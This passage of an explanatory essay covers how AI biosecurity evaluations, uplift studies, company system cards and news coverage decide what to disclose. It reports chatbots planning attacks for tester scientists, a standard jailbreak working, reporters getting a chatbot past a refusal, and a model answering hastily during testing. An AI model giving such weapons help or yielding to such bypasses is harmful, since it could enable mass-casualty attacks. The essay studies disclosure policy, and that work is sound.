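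An AI evaluation can create the same dilemma. If evaluators publish which kinds of work a model makes easier, attackers may learn where to use it, but a company that screens orders for laboratory materials may also learn what to look for. Lewis and colleagues suggest asking whether information could substitute for something attackers lack, such as money or experience. They also recommend looking ahead, because information that is nearly useless today may become dangerous when a technique gets cheaper. Similarly, a weakness that matters little in this year's AI models could matter a great deal in a more capable one.

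### The break-even calculation

The invented numbers used earlier can show how large the benefits of publication would have to be. A full report raised expected successful attacks from 0.010 to 0.024 a year, by doubling the attempts from 2 to 4 and improving each one's chance of success. Suppose it also prompts safeguards that cut the chance of success by a share *s*. Publication breaks even when

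0.024 × (1 − *s*) = 0.010

so *s* = 1 − 0.010/0.024, or about 58%. If the safeguards do better than this, the report prevents more attacks than it causes.

The answer changes if the attention would come anyway, perhaps because another group is about to announce the same finding. Attempts would then double with or without this report, so the baseline for comparison is 0.020 instead of 0.010, and the safeguards need to cut the chance of success by only about 17%. The table also includes a report that announces the finding but leaves out the useful content.

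| If this evaluator stays silent | Expected successes per year | Cut needed after a full report | Cut needed after a report of the finding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hears of the finding | 0.010 | 58% | 50% |
| Someone else announces the finding | 0.020 | 17% | 0% |
| Someone else publishes everything | 0.024 | 0% | 0% |

The zeros rest on the assumption that a second report attracts no further attention, which may be too optimistic. The second row also gives an evaluator who wants to publish an incentive to predict that somebody else will announce the finding first, since that prediction lowers the bar from 58% to 17%.

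Publishing the details needs a separate justification from announcing the finding. In the first row, suppose that announcing the finding alone would prompt safeguards that cut the chance of success by half. Adding the details is worthwhile only if other people use them to increase that reduction to more than 58%. Readers who only need to know that a problem exists won't do that, but someone designing a new safeguard might.

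A safeguard counts towards the reduction in risk from publishing only if it wouldn't exist otherwise. When SecureBio found a weakness in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI repaired it before the public knew, so the repair couldn't count as a benefit of a later report. Publication adds a benefit only if it reaches people whom a private message wouldn't, or puts public pressure on a company that has ignored one. Zhang and colleagues relied on such wider benefits when they defended publishing their study of novices.

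### What the sum leaves out

Attackers can read a report on the day it appears, while safeguards take time. If the safeguards in the first row arrive a year late, the first year has 0.024 expected successes instead of 0.010. For a full report to break even over five years, the safeguards it prompts would then need to cut expected successes by about 73% in the remaining four years, up from 58%. An evaluator can shorten this delay by warning developers privately before publishing.

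An evaluator can publish a withheld report later, but can't withdraw it once it's published. This favours waiting, particularly if the evaluator expects a better test or a fix soon. But waiting can also do permanent harm, because a warning about a model's abilities is much less useful after the developer has released the weights.

Uncertain inputs further increase how much safeguards must reduce the chance of success. Suppose publicity seems equally likely to leave attempts at 2 a year or raise them to 8. With a 0.6% chance of success per attempt, a full report would lead to 0.012 or 0.048 expected successes a year, an average of 0.030. The safeguards would have to cut the chance of success by 67%. An evaluator who assumed 4 attempts as a compromise, because it is twice the low figure and half the high one, would require a cut of only 58%, which is too low.

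Lewis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They think uncertainty calls for caution, because underestimating a hazard usually has worse consequences than overestimating it. They also consider information that clarifies the size of a hazard very valuable. An uplift study can provide it, so their advice is a reason to run the study and give the results to people who can use them, even if it is also a reason not to post everything online.

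The calculation also treats all successful attacks as equally harmful, though a report could steer attackers towards something deadlier. And it leaves out benefits other than stopping attacks, such as preventing a government from restricting harmless research or helping evaluators improve a bad test. Since nobody has reliable values for the inputs, the result shouldn't decide a case by itself. It is most useful for showing what someone who favours publication has to believe. In the first row, they have to believe that publicity would prompt safeguards strong enough to stop more than half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

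### Scores in place of estimates

Few organisations will want to estimate the number of attacks per year. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler method, based on scores from 1 to 5, in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*. They developed it at RAND, an American research organisation, to decide what to publish from its biosecurity research, including work on AI. The working paper hasn't been peer reviewed.

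Before the research begins, the lead researcher fills in a short form about what hazardous information the project might produce, who could misuse it, and what benefits would be lost if nobody published it. A longer form follows within eight weeks of the start. The researchers complete both forms again at the end, before publication, in case the project has produced something unexpected.

The longer form has four questions about the likelihood of harm and four about its consequences. The researchers average the scores for each set, adjust them, and find the matching square on a five-by-five grid, which divides projects into four risk groups.

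| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Don't do the research |

For example, a project with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2 is in the intermediate group. The organisation's leaders mainly consider a project's group, but they also read the researchers' written answers about risks and benefits.

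Starting early is an advantage because people can discuss what to withhold before they know whether the results will be embarrassing. The grid is less suitable for rare catastrophes. Atanda and colleagues warn that it can give the same likelihood score to a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance. For an attack that would kill 10,000 people, that is the difference between one expected death and 100. The invented report above raises the yearly chance of a successful attack from about 1% to 2.4%, but the likelihood score would stay at 1. The grid could therefore show no difference between publishing the report and withholding it.

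Atanda and colleagues recommend judging unlikely but severe events carefully, possibly by calculating the expected harm directly. Biological attacks are such events, so people who evaluate AI for biosecurity will often need to do this calculation, even though the scores were meant to make it unnecessary.

The method also leaves the decision with the organisation's leaders, who can call in a board of internal and external experts but don't have to follow its advice. This may suit a research institute, but an AI company's leaders would be judging evidence about their own product, a situation that worries Ho and Berg. Restricted sharing has a weakness too. An expert whom the RAND team consulted warned that information is very hard to control once a government has it, even if only people with a need to know are supposed to see it.

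### When any one of several people can publish

An evaluator can correctly decide to withhold a finding and then see someone else publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this happens too often even when everyone wants to do the right thing. The "unilateralist's curse" is that when each person in a group can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits decides for all of them.

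Suppose that publishing a finding would do more harm than good, and that ten independent evaluators have it. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is worthwhile. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, so the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

With five evaluators the chance would be 41%, and with twenty it would be 88%. None of them needs to be reckless or biased. Something similar happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

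The calculation assumes that the evaluators make mistakes independently. If they all follow the same guide, they are more likely to make the same mistake, so the chance that at least one publishes is lower but the chance that they all do is higher. The number of people who know the finding also matters. The results of a private test may be known only to the developer and one outside evaluator, while anyone with access to a popular chatbot might rediscover one of its weaknesses.

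Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The first is for the group's members to share their evidence and try to agree. With an information hazard, however, sharing the evidence may be the act in dispute, so evaluators might have to discuss the finding in general terms or within a trusted network.

The second remedy requires no communication. Before publishing, each evaluator assumes they are the most optimistic member of the group, because their decision changes the outcome only in that case, and demands stronger evidence. In one version of the mathematical model, a person acting alone should proceed if the benefits seem to exceed the harms at all. If four people could each proceed, each should do so only if their estimate of the net benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. People rarely know their typical error this precisely, but the model still shows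 that members of even a small group should be much more cautious than someone acting alone.

The third remedy is to defer to the group while still disagreeing with it. An evaluator could follow an existing rule, accept a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would turn out and act on that. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they suspended certain genetic experiments until they could agree on guidelines at a conference the following year. Scientific journals later agreed on procedures for screening papers that might help someone make a weapon.

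Letting any member of a group block publication creates the opposite problem. If ten reviewers must all approve a useful report and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that someone blocks it is again 65%. A company that sends a report past its lawyers, its safety team, a government agency and several outside experts may therefore withhold too much, even if all of them are sensible. A majority vote avoids both problems better than either rule, because one unusual judgement can't decide the outcome.

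There is a historical objection to this deference. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might not have improved history. But they reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that a vote including the wider public might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that past societies were often too deferential for other reasons, so a push towards acting alone could have done some good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, makes their concession about history central to its case against their principle.

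That last reply matters for AI companies because the model rests on the assumption that everyone acts for the common good. A company has commercial reasons to withhold a worrying result about its own product, and the gaps that Ho and Berg found suggest that such pressures can outweigh any tendency to publish too much. Independent researchers face the opposite pressure, since they are rewarded for publishing and alarming results attract attention. The advice to demand stronger evidence before publishing therefore suits a researcher with an alarming finding that several colleagues have chosen to withhold. A company has more reason to question its own caution when it alone withholds a kind of result that its competitors publish.

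## How researchers and AI companies have reported their results

In February 2026, two research teams published studies of how much 2025 AI models help beginners with biology. Zhang and colleagues found a large effect on problems solved at a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found no significant effect on laboratory work. The teams also differed in what they published and how they justified it.

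### Two studies of similar models

The 57 novices in Zhang and colleagues' study fell into two groups. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between AI and the internet alone, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one long computing task, with or without AI. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours.

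The odds ratio of 4.16 explained earlier has a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, so the overall benefit is clear, but AI didn't help on every task. On one long task the AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%, possibly because the researchers had given everyone the most important scientific paper. If so, some of AI's advantage on other tasks may have come from helping people find information. Novices also didn't get the models' full benefit. On one test, the models scored 49% by themselves, while novices using them scored 25%.

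Hong and colleagues asked 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to do five tasks that together model how a scientist would make a virus from its genetic sequence, using safe substitute materials. Participants worked without help from staff in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

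The main comparison could show little because there were only nine successes in all. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. To learn more from the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions of the analysis are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this range, which includes both a modest disadvantage and a large benefit.

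The studies probably disagree because they tested different kinds of work. Zhang and colleagues graded answers, while Hong and colleagues graded what people had made. Beginners in the laboratory had to notice wrong advice and carry out good advice by hand, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Better models can't explain the disagreement, since participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and the laboratory trial used models with their safety classifiers switched off.

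### What each team published

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Problems solved at a computer | Laboratory tasks with safe materials |
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Main result | Accuracy of about 5% without AI, just over 17% with it | Core tasks completed by 6.6% without AI, 5.2% with it |
| Disclosed | Models, names of tests, scores on each test, behaviour linked to success | Models, detailed methods, pass marks, analysis plan, computer code |
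| Left out | Operational and instructional detail | Participants' chat logs |
| Justification | The researchers' own impact statement | Approval by an advisory board |

Hong and colleagues were unusually open about their methods. They printed the pass mark for every task, named the equipment and materials, and linked to their analysis plan and code. They also disclosed changes that could have looked bad, such as lowering the pass mark for one task after the trial ended but before they knew which samples came from which group.

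The Frontier Model Forum would share the full methods of an uplift study only with trusted networks. Hong and colleagues could publish more because they had designed their trial to avoid most of the hazard. They gave participants goals without instructions, so the paper mainly describes what counted as success. They also kept the tasks biologically separate, so that nobody carried out one project from start to finish. This made the trial less realistic. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than the real work.

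The chat logs are probably the most sensitive material from the trial because they contain the responses about laboratory work that people received from models without classifiers. Other evaluators would find the logs valuable for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues left out operational detail but gave separate scores for each test and identified the task on which AI made the largest difference. The Forum's tiers would restrict this sort of analysis to trusted networks.

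### Does "informed openness" justify publication?

In a five-sentence impact statement, Zhang and colleagues concede that the finding is a "barrier-lowering" attention hazard but defend publishing it on a principle they call "informed openness". They argue that concealing the evidence would hold back governance, training and access controls, and that publishing it without operational detail helps prevention by warning the biosecurity community before such abilities become widespread.

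This argument compares publication with concealment but leaves out private disclosure. The team could have warned biosecurity specialists through a trusted network, so it needed a reason to tell everyone else. The paper contains one, though not in the impact statement. Zhang and colleagues call on governments and developers either to show that AI models don't make dangerous biology much easier or to add much stronger safeguards. Voters and journalists can't support that demand without seeing the evidence for it.

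The claim to provide an early warning is weaker because participants used models that were already available in 2025, so attackers had been able to try the same thing for months. But this also makes the paper's publication easier to defend, since a curious person with a chatbot could have discovered most of what it revealed.

As discussed earlier, the finding is also an idea hazard, but the statement doesn't mention this. It also doesn't mention using a restrained tone, which was the obvious precaution if attention was the main worry.

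The statement also goes further than the study can support. All the work was done on computers, and Zhang and colleagues call the effect in real laboratories an urgent open question. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that a lack of practical skill is still a serious barrier in the laboratory. Publication was probably the right choice, but mainly because the models were already available and the public had a stake in the result.

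Before Hong and colleagues published their paper, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing it and authorised publication. This appears to be the board that the Frontier Model Forum described in 2025. Such a board can restrain researchers who are keen to publish, but the paper does not explain how the board reached its decision.

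The board was also not fully independent, because two of the trial's funders, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on it. The Forum's members include the companies whose models the participants used, and a finding that the models gave no significant benefit is convenient for those companies. The trial did have safeguards against interference. The funders had no authority over its design, according to Hong and colleagues, and the researchers registered their main measure before participants began work. It is still impossible to know whether the board would have authorised publishing a frightening result.

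### What attackers and policymakers learn

Zhang and colleagues' positive result could persuade an attacker that lack of training no longer matters. A careful reader would also find reasons to doubt this, since even with AI, novices were right only about one time in six after adjustment. When they reported being 100% confident, their average score was about 45%, so someone who trusted such answers in a laboratory would often fail without knowing why.

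For a policymaker, the same result is evidence that chatbots make specialist knowledge easier to obtain. It supports stronger safeguards against certain kinds of help, but it can't show how many people would succeed at an entire project.

The null result in the laboratory could discourage an attacker. Very few people succeeded even with eight weeks of paid time and full equipment, and AI didn't noticeably improve their chances. But an attacker who reads beyond the abstract will find the more encouraging result that, at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group had got that far. AI seemed to help people start and make progress, even though it didn't help more of them finish.

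Policymakers might make a different mistake and read "no significant difference" as "safe". Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that AI has no effect and that it doubles the odds, and then hears only that the result was not significant. That outcome would occur 64% of the time if AI doubles the odds, and about 95% of the time if it has no effect. The probability of a doubling should therefore fall from 50% to

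0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%

The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, so the same calculation gives 22% for a tripling. The AI group did slightly worse, so the exact counts are somewhat stronger evidence against a large benefit than the headline alone. But an official who hears only the headline has little reason to rule out a moderate benefit.

The low success rate may be the more useful finding. Pilot simulations had led the researchers to expect 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Specialists and forecasters with good track records predicted 12% and 27% for the same two groups. All of them underestimated the practical difficulty. Officials should remember this when experts estimate what beginners could do.

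A null result also goes out of date faster than a positive one. Hong and colleagues warn against using their null result to estimate the worst case for the most advanced models, and a chart by Rodriguez and colleagues shows that AI advice had become more accurate by 2026. If a 2025 model can do something, its successors probably can too, but readers can infer much less about later models from a 2025 model's failure.

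### "Treat as", "judge" and "determine"

Companies must use their test results to decide how to release a model, and readers can easily misread the wording of that decision. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It explained that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" and that several small improvements could together take a model over the threshold. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5 Thinking in August 2025.

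Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic applied both thresholds in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards for general release. Anthropic later assessed Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in the same way.

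| Date | Model | The company's position on its lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treats it as High, without definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | Treats it as High, without definitive evidence |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treats it as having CB-1 capabilities |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treats it as having CB-1 capabilities |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Judges that it has CB-1 capabilities |
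| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Has determined that both are High |

The first four rows describe a choice of safeguards, and the last two describe a conclusion about the model. A headline saying that a model "can help build a weapon" would therefore be wrong for the first four. The later wording is firmer, but the change of verb is not a good measure of how much the danger has grown. In September, for example, Anthropic summarised CB-1 as meaningful help with synthesising a known weapon, while its June definition also required help with using the weapon and serious potential for catastrophe. The difference may only be due to abbreviation.

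Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model was too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class experts, but could speed up an expert team and improve the team's chances of success. It rated the overall risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model.

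Outsiders can scrutinise a result more closely when the company explains its tests than when it publishes only its conclusion. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 seemed to date from May 2026. The reviewers urged the company to develop new tests with other organisations, run more studies with people and commission independent assessments of the risk. They could make these criticisms because Anthropic had named its tests and explained what each was for.

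### What companies leave out, and why

In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI summarized its internal report on biological and chemical safeguards but withheld details "not suitable for public disclosure". This was the card's main omission, and OpenAI said it was concerned about helping attackers. It also left out details of attacks, unrelated to biology, in which a web page contains hidden instructions for the model, to avoid giving future attackers a "roadmap".

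The same card is much more open about its evaluation results. OpenAI described tests by its own staff, outside experts and SecureBio, and compared several scores with those of human experts. It disclosed that the model had begun giving hastier answers during part of SecureBio's testing, which lowered its scores, so readers know not to take those scores as reassurance. It also reported a weakness that might discourage an attacker. Experts who spent several hours with a version without safeguards found that it still gave wrong details, which could set a partly trained person back by months and waste thousands of dollars.

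Some of the other expert comments are harder to justify publishing. OpenAI published SecureBio's view that a particular ability would be especially useful to a malicious actor, and described that ability. The comment included no procedure, so it wasn't much of a data hazard, but attackers could learn from it what specialists thought they should use the model for. OpenAI could have told readers that outside testers had found a worrying new ability, and given the specifics only to people who could act on them.

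Anthropic has a reason to publish less that is unrelated to hazards. If a model may have crossed a threshold but already has the required safeguards, the company may publish less of its analysis of whether the model crossed it. The answer then matters less to the company's risk assessment, because the stronger safeguards are in place either way.

This makes sense for deciding whether to release one company's model, but it is less helpful for other decisions. A government planning its defences needs to know what the model can do without safeguards, and so does a developer about to release the weights of a similar model. If Anthropic explains less because its own safeguards are adequate, these readers lose some of this information for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

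The June card nevertheless includes some details that Anthropic might have been justified in keeping secret. It lists the kinds of work in which expert testers thought the model helped most, and those in which it made mistakes. Attackers could use the list to decide when to rely on the model and when to check its answers.

Anthropic could be open about one of its most important tests because the task was beneficial. Six biologists, each working with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in the field. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three specialist teams. Anthropic considered this result its strongest single piece of evidence about CB-2. Judges estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

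Because Anthropic disclosed the number of teams, readers can see how weak this evidence is. If specialist knowledge made no difference and every ranking of the six teams were equally likely, the chance that teams without a specialist would take the top two places is

3/6 × 2/5 = 20%

The result is therefore consistent with AI having removed the specialists' advantage, but it doesn't show that non-specialists with AI are better. No group worked without AI, so we can't tell how large that advantage would normally be, and the time saved was only the judges' estimate. A summary that gave only the verdict would have left all of this out.

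### Reporting what users did

Even a well-documented test can't show whether anyone would misuse the ability it measures. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) addresses that question by describing what real users did with Claude. It covers many kinds of misuse, including five cases from biology. Anthropic believed it was the first to publish this kind of evidence about possible work on biological weapons.

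All five cases involved research that could serve either medicine or weapons. In one, Anthropic's filters blocked the requests that prompted its investigation. In another, the filters confined a scientist to weaker models, which gave mostly clerical help. In two others, the work went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed its filters mainly to keep beginners from making known weapons. Anthropic used these two cases to argue for restricting its models' most advanced biological abilities to vetted users. To judge this proposal, readers need to know broadly what the filters allow, but that information is also useful to attackers.

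The company wrote that it was withholding the names of institutions and countries, and the specific biological agents and techniques, to protect the people involved. They were working scientists, the company did not claim that they intended harm, and naming them or their laboratories could put them in danger. Protecting scientists calls for different omissions than keeping useful facts from attackers, because a company has to remove anything that colleagues might recognise, even if it would be useless to an attacker.

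Anthropic didn't follow its own rule consistently. Some of the case descriptions name a virus or describe the aims of the research in some detail. Specialist fields are small, so a colleague may be able to guess whose work it is from the subject of the project and the type of institution behind it. Other readers can learn from the same details which research Anthropic considers most worrying.

The five cases can't show how common such use is, because Anthropic chose them as examples. When it separately examined 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", it found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not conclude that Claude was making a biological attack imminent. Outsiders can't inspect the conversations or compare the users with similar scientists who lacked access to Claude, so they rely on the company's interpretation even more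 than they do with an evaluation.

Some of the coverage changed that interpretation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that scientists had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic had not claimed. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* was more accurate, referring to research that "could potentially aid" the development of such weapons. The Examiner's wording might attract more attackers, and it is unfair to scientists whom Anthropic had tried to protect.

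### What the law lets companies redact

California and the European Union have both set rules for what AI companies publish about catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new advanced model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. Developers may redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the complete version for five years.

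The public safety ground could cover a hazardous test question, and perhaps a finding whose main danger is the attention it would attract. The duty to explain makes it harder to pass off a trade secret as a hazard. But the explanation can be vague if a fuller one would reveal too much, and then the public still can't tell a real hazard from an excuse.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most advanced models. They publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce those risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. This resembles the Forum's tiers, except that the full report goes to a regulator instead of the trusted network.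 Californian law puts more weight on telling the public when information has been removed.

Readers can sometimes see that a company has removed something without learning what it was. For example, the contents page of one of Anthropic's risk reports includes an entry that reads "[Appendix redacted]". It is much harder to notice when a company leaves an analysis out from the beginning. Both sets of rules ask for summaries, so a company that considers a question unimportant can answer it in a sentence and have nothing to redact.

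## How journalists decide what to print

Companies and researchers can remove hazardous material from their own reports, but a tester may show it to a journalist, who then also has to decide what to leave out. In April 2026 the New York Times published Gabriel J.X. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, an investigation based on more than a dozen conversations between scientists and chatbots. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted it as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, which describes what the scientists and the Times withheld.

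### Reasons for leaving things out

An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release. He told the Times that the chatbot had planned an attack, answering questions he hadn't thought to ask. He asked the paper to leave out the pathogen's name and other specifics because he feared inspiring an attack. He didn't name the chatbot because of a confidentiality agreement with its maker.

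Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the newspaper some of his conversations and held back others that he considered too dangerous to share. A scientist in the Midwest described his own test but asked for anonymity because he feared professional reprisals.

The article withholds the pathogen's name to protect the public and the chatbot's name because of a confidentiality agreement, which mainly protects a company. It gives both reasons, so readers can tell them apart. Even without the agreement, the Times would have had some reason not to name the chatbot. Relman thought the safeguards its maker added after his tests were insufficient, and an attacker who knew the name could have looked for the remaining weaknesses.

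The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One called some of the chatbots' strategies "remarkably creative and realistic", and another thought some of the chats could help skilled biologists refine a plan. The Times didn't report how many of the seven shared each view. Readers would have learned more from a count than from the quotations, particularly if the experts had separately judged how much each conversation would help a beginner and how much it would help a specialist.

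Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. The Times also discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which readers may want to consider when weighing its criticism of the company.

Esvelt held back the conversations he found most dangerous, so the examples printed in the article may understate what chatbots can do. They may also overstate how often chatbots give dangerous answers, because scientists who want to warn the public have little reason to share conversations in which a chatbot gave a useless answer. The article doesn't say how many attempts produced the conversations it describes.

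### Could publicity make companies act?

Esvelt and other scientists told the Times that they worry that news articles could give attackers a road map. They also hope that public scrutiny will push companies to make their products safer. Esvelt added that companies can't fix a problem if no expert warns them about it.

Relman considered the new safeguards inadequate, so he had a reason to go beyond a private warning. But because he couldn't name the chatbot, his account put little pressure on its maker in particular. Customers didn't know which product to avoid, and any company could let readers assume the chatbot was a competitor's.

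The article includes two signs that companies respond to warnings. Google told the Times its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, and Esvelt said Anthropic had adjusted its filters to block one subject. Both changes came before the article appeared, so its publication can't have caused them, although the prospect of bad publicity may have contributed.

### Which details did readers need?

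Some of the printed details are informative and nearly harmless. One chatbot's answer was 8,000 words long, and the scientist who requested it said it was partly wrong but could still have helped someone with bad intentions. In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly warned that a request was dangerous, then carried out a version of it with a harmless material. Readers learn that the chatbot went ahead despite its warnings, but that it didn't model the release of a weapon.

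Other details were less useful to readers. The article names the equipment in one conversation, the source of a toxin in another, and the kind of place where Relman's imagined attack would happen. Most readers can't tell whether any of these ideas would work, so they depend on the experts' opinions. The article could have described the kind of assistance a chatbot gave with a phrase such as "help with delivering a weapon." Each specific idea gives an attacker something to look into, even if it is already public.

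The best defence of printing such details is that vague claims are hard to believe, especially when three companies deny the danger. Without an example, a sceptical reader might suspect that "too dangerous to print" hides an unimpressive answer. But one example does much to remove that suspicion, and the article has several. Each additional example adds less credibility and gives an attacker another idea.

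The reporters also tested safeguards themselves. They reported that a standard jailbreak worked on ChatGPT but did not print its wording. This was a good compromise, since readers needed to know only the result. In a second test, they got a chatbot to give an answer it had first refused to give, and they described the method in enough detail for a reader to repeat it. The chatbot's maker replied that this behaviour was deliberate and explained why. Readers could follow that exchange only if they knew what the reporters had done, which was a reason to print the method. However, the Frontier Model Forum's tiers would restrict such a method at least until someone had fixed the weakness.

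The article also identifies the company whose latest model did worst in a test of refusals. The Forum warns against drawing this kind of attention to a vulnerable model. But unlike information about a piece of equipment, the ranking is useful to customers and officials, who can ask the company to do better.

### What survived when other outlets retold the story

The Times article contains two important caveats: most experts think a major biological catastrophe is unlikely, and a person would still need real-world expertise to follow a chatbot's instructions. In The Star, the caveat about likelihood appears in the seventh paragraph, after most of Relman's story. The point about expertise first appears in the thirteenth, where the article attributes it to sceptics.

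Five rewrites show what happened to these caveats:

- Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*
- an article by SFist, a San Francisco news site
- *Experts warn of chatbot cunning in biological weapon tests*, on the technology site Techstrong
- da Costa, in *Leading AI Models Just Taught Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, for Gadget Review
- Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*

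| Rewrite | Relman's remark that the chatbot was "chilling" | Other scientists' examples | Companies' replies | Expertise still needed | Catastrophe unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ynet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SFist | Yes | In general terms | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Experts warn of chatbot cunning in biological weapon tests* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| da Costa | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
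| Futurism | Yes | No | Yes | No | In the last paragraph |

All five articles kept some version of the companies' replies, and four kept Relman's remark, but only two kept the judgement that a catastrophe is unlikely. Five articles are too few to establish a pattern, though Bostrom's idea of an evocation hazard would suggest that journalists repeat a vivid remark more often than a probability. Journalists are also used to including a company's denial, whereas nobody complains if they leave out a probability.

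A news story can keep the caveats without repeating the hazardous examples. SFist dropped most of the specific ideas and still explained what the scientists had found, how the companies had replied and why expertise matters. Ynet kept nearly all the caveats but spread most of the specific ideas to a new audience. An editor could combine the strengths of both by adding how likely a catastrophe is to SFist's version.

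Futurism's was the only rewrite to include the reason for withholding the pathogen's name, and it changed that reason. It reported that Relman refused to name either the pathogen or the company for fear of inspiring someone. This makes a confidentiality agreement look like a safety precaution, and readers lose the chance to ask whether a company should be able to silence its testers this way.

Rewriting also made some examples more alarming. The Techstrong article described a conversation about a harmless material as one about "deadly pathogens", and called a toxin that wasn't meant to kill "lethal". Futurism called the instructions Relman received "viable", although the Times didn't report that anyone had tested them. Da Costa wrote that chatbots give such instructions "to anyone who asks", but the conversations in the investigation came mainly from specialists, who know what to ask and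 can recognise a useful answer.

Coverage can also exaggerate in the companies' favour. OpenAI told the Times that one example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". GNET, a website for research on extremism and technology, attributed this claim to developers in general, applied it to the examples as a group and limited it to untrained people. OpenAI's statement was about a single conversation and covered any user.

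Some retellings come from institutions that readers may trust more than a news site. The MIT Media Lab, at Esvelt's university, posted an extract from Dance that included the alarming examples and Esvelt's warnings but neither caveat. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, keeps a database of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) calls the chatbots' plans "actionable", omits the companies' replies and classifies the story as an incident involving harm. That classification is based partly on the arrest of a man in India who had consulted AI. The Times reported only that police had accused him of plotting an attack, and that OpenAI said he had sought information already available online. Someone counting incidents in such a database could mistake an alleged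 plot for an attack that took place.

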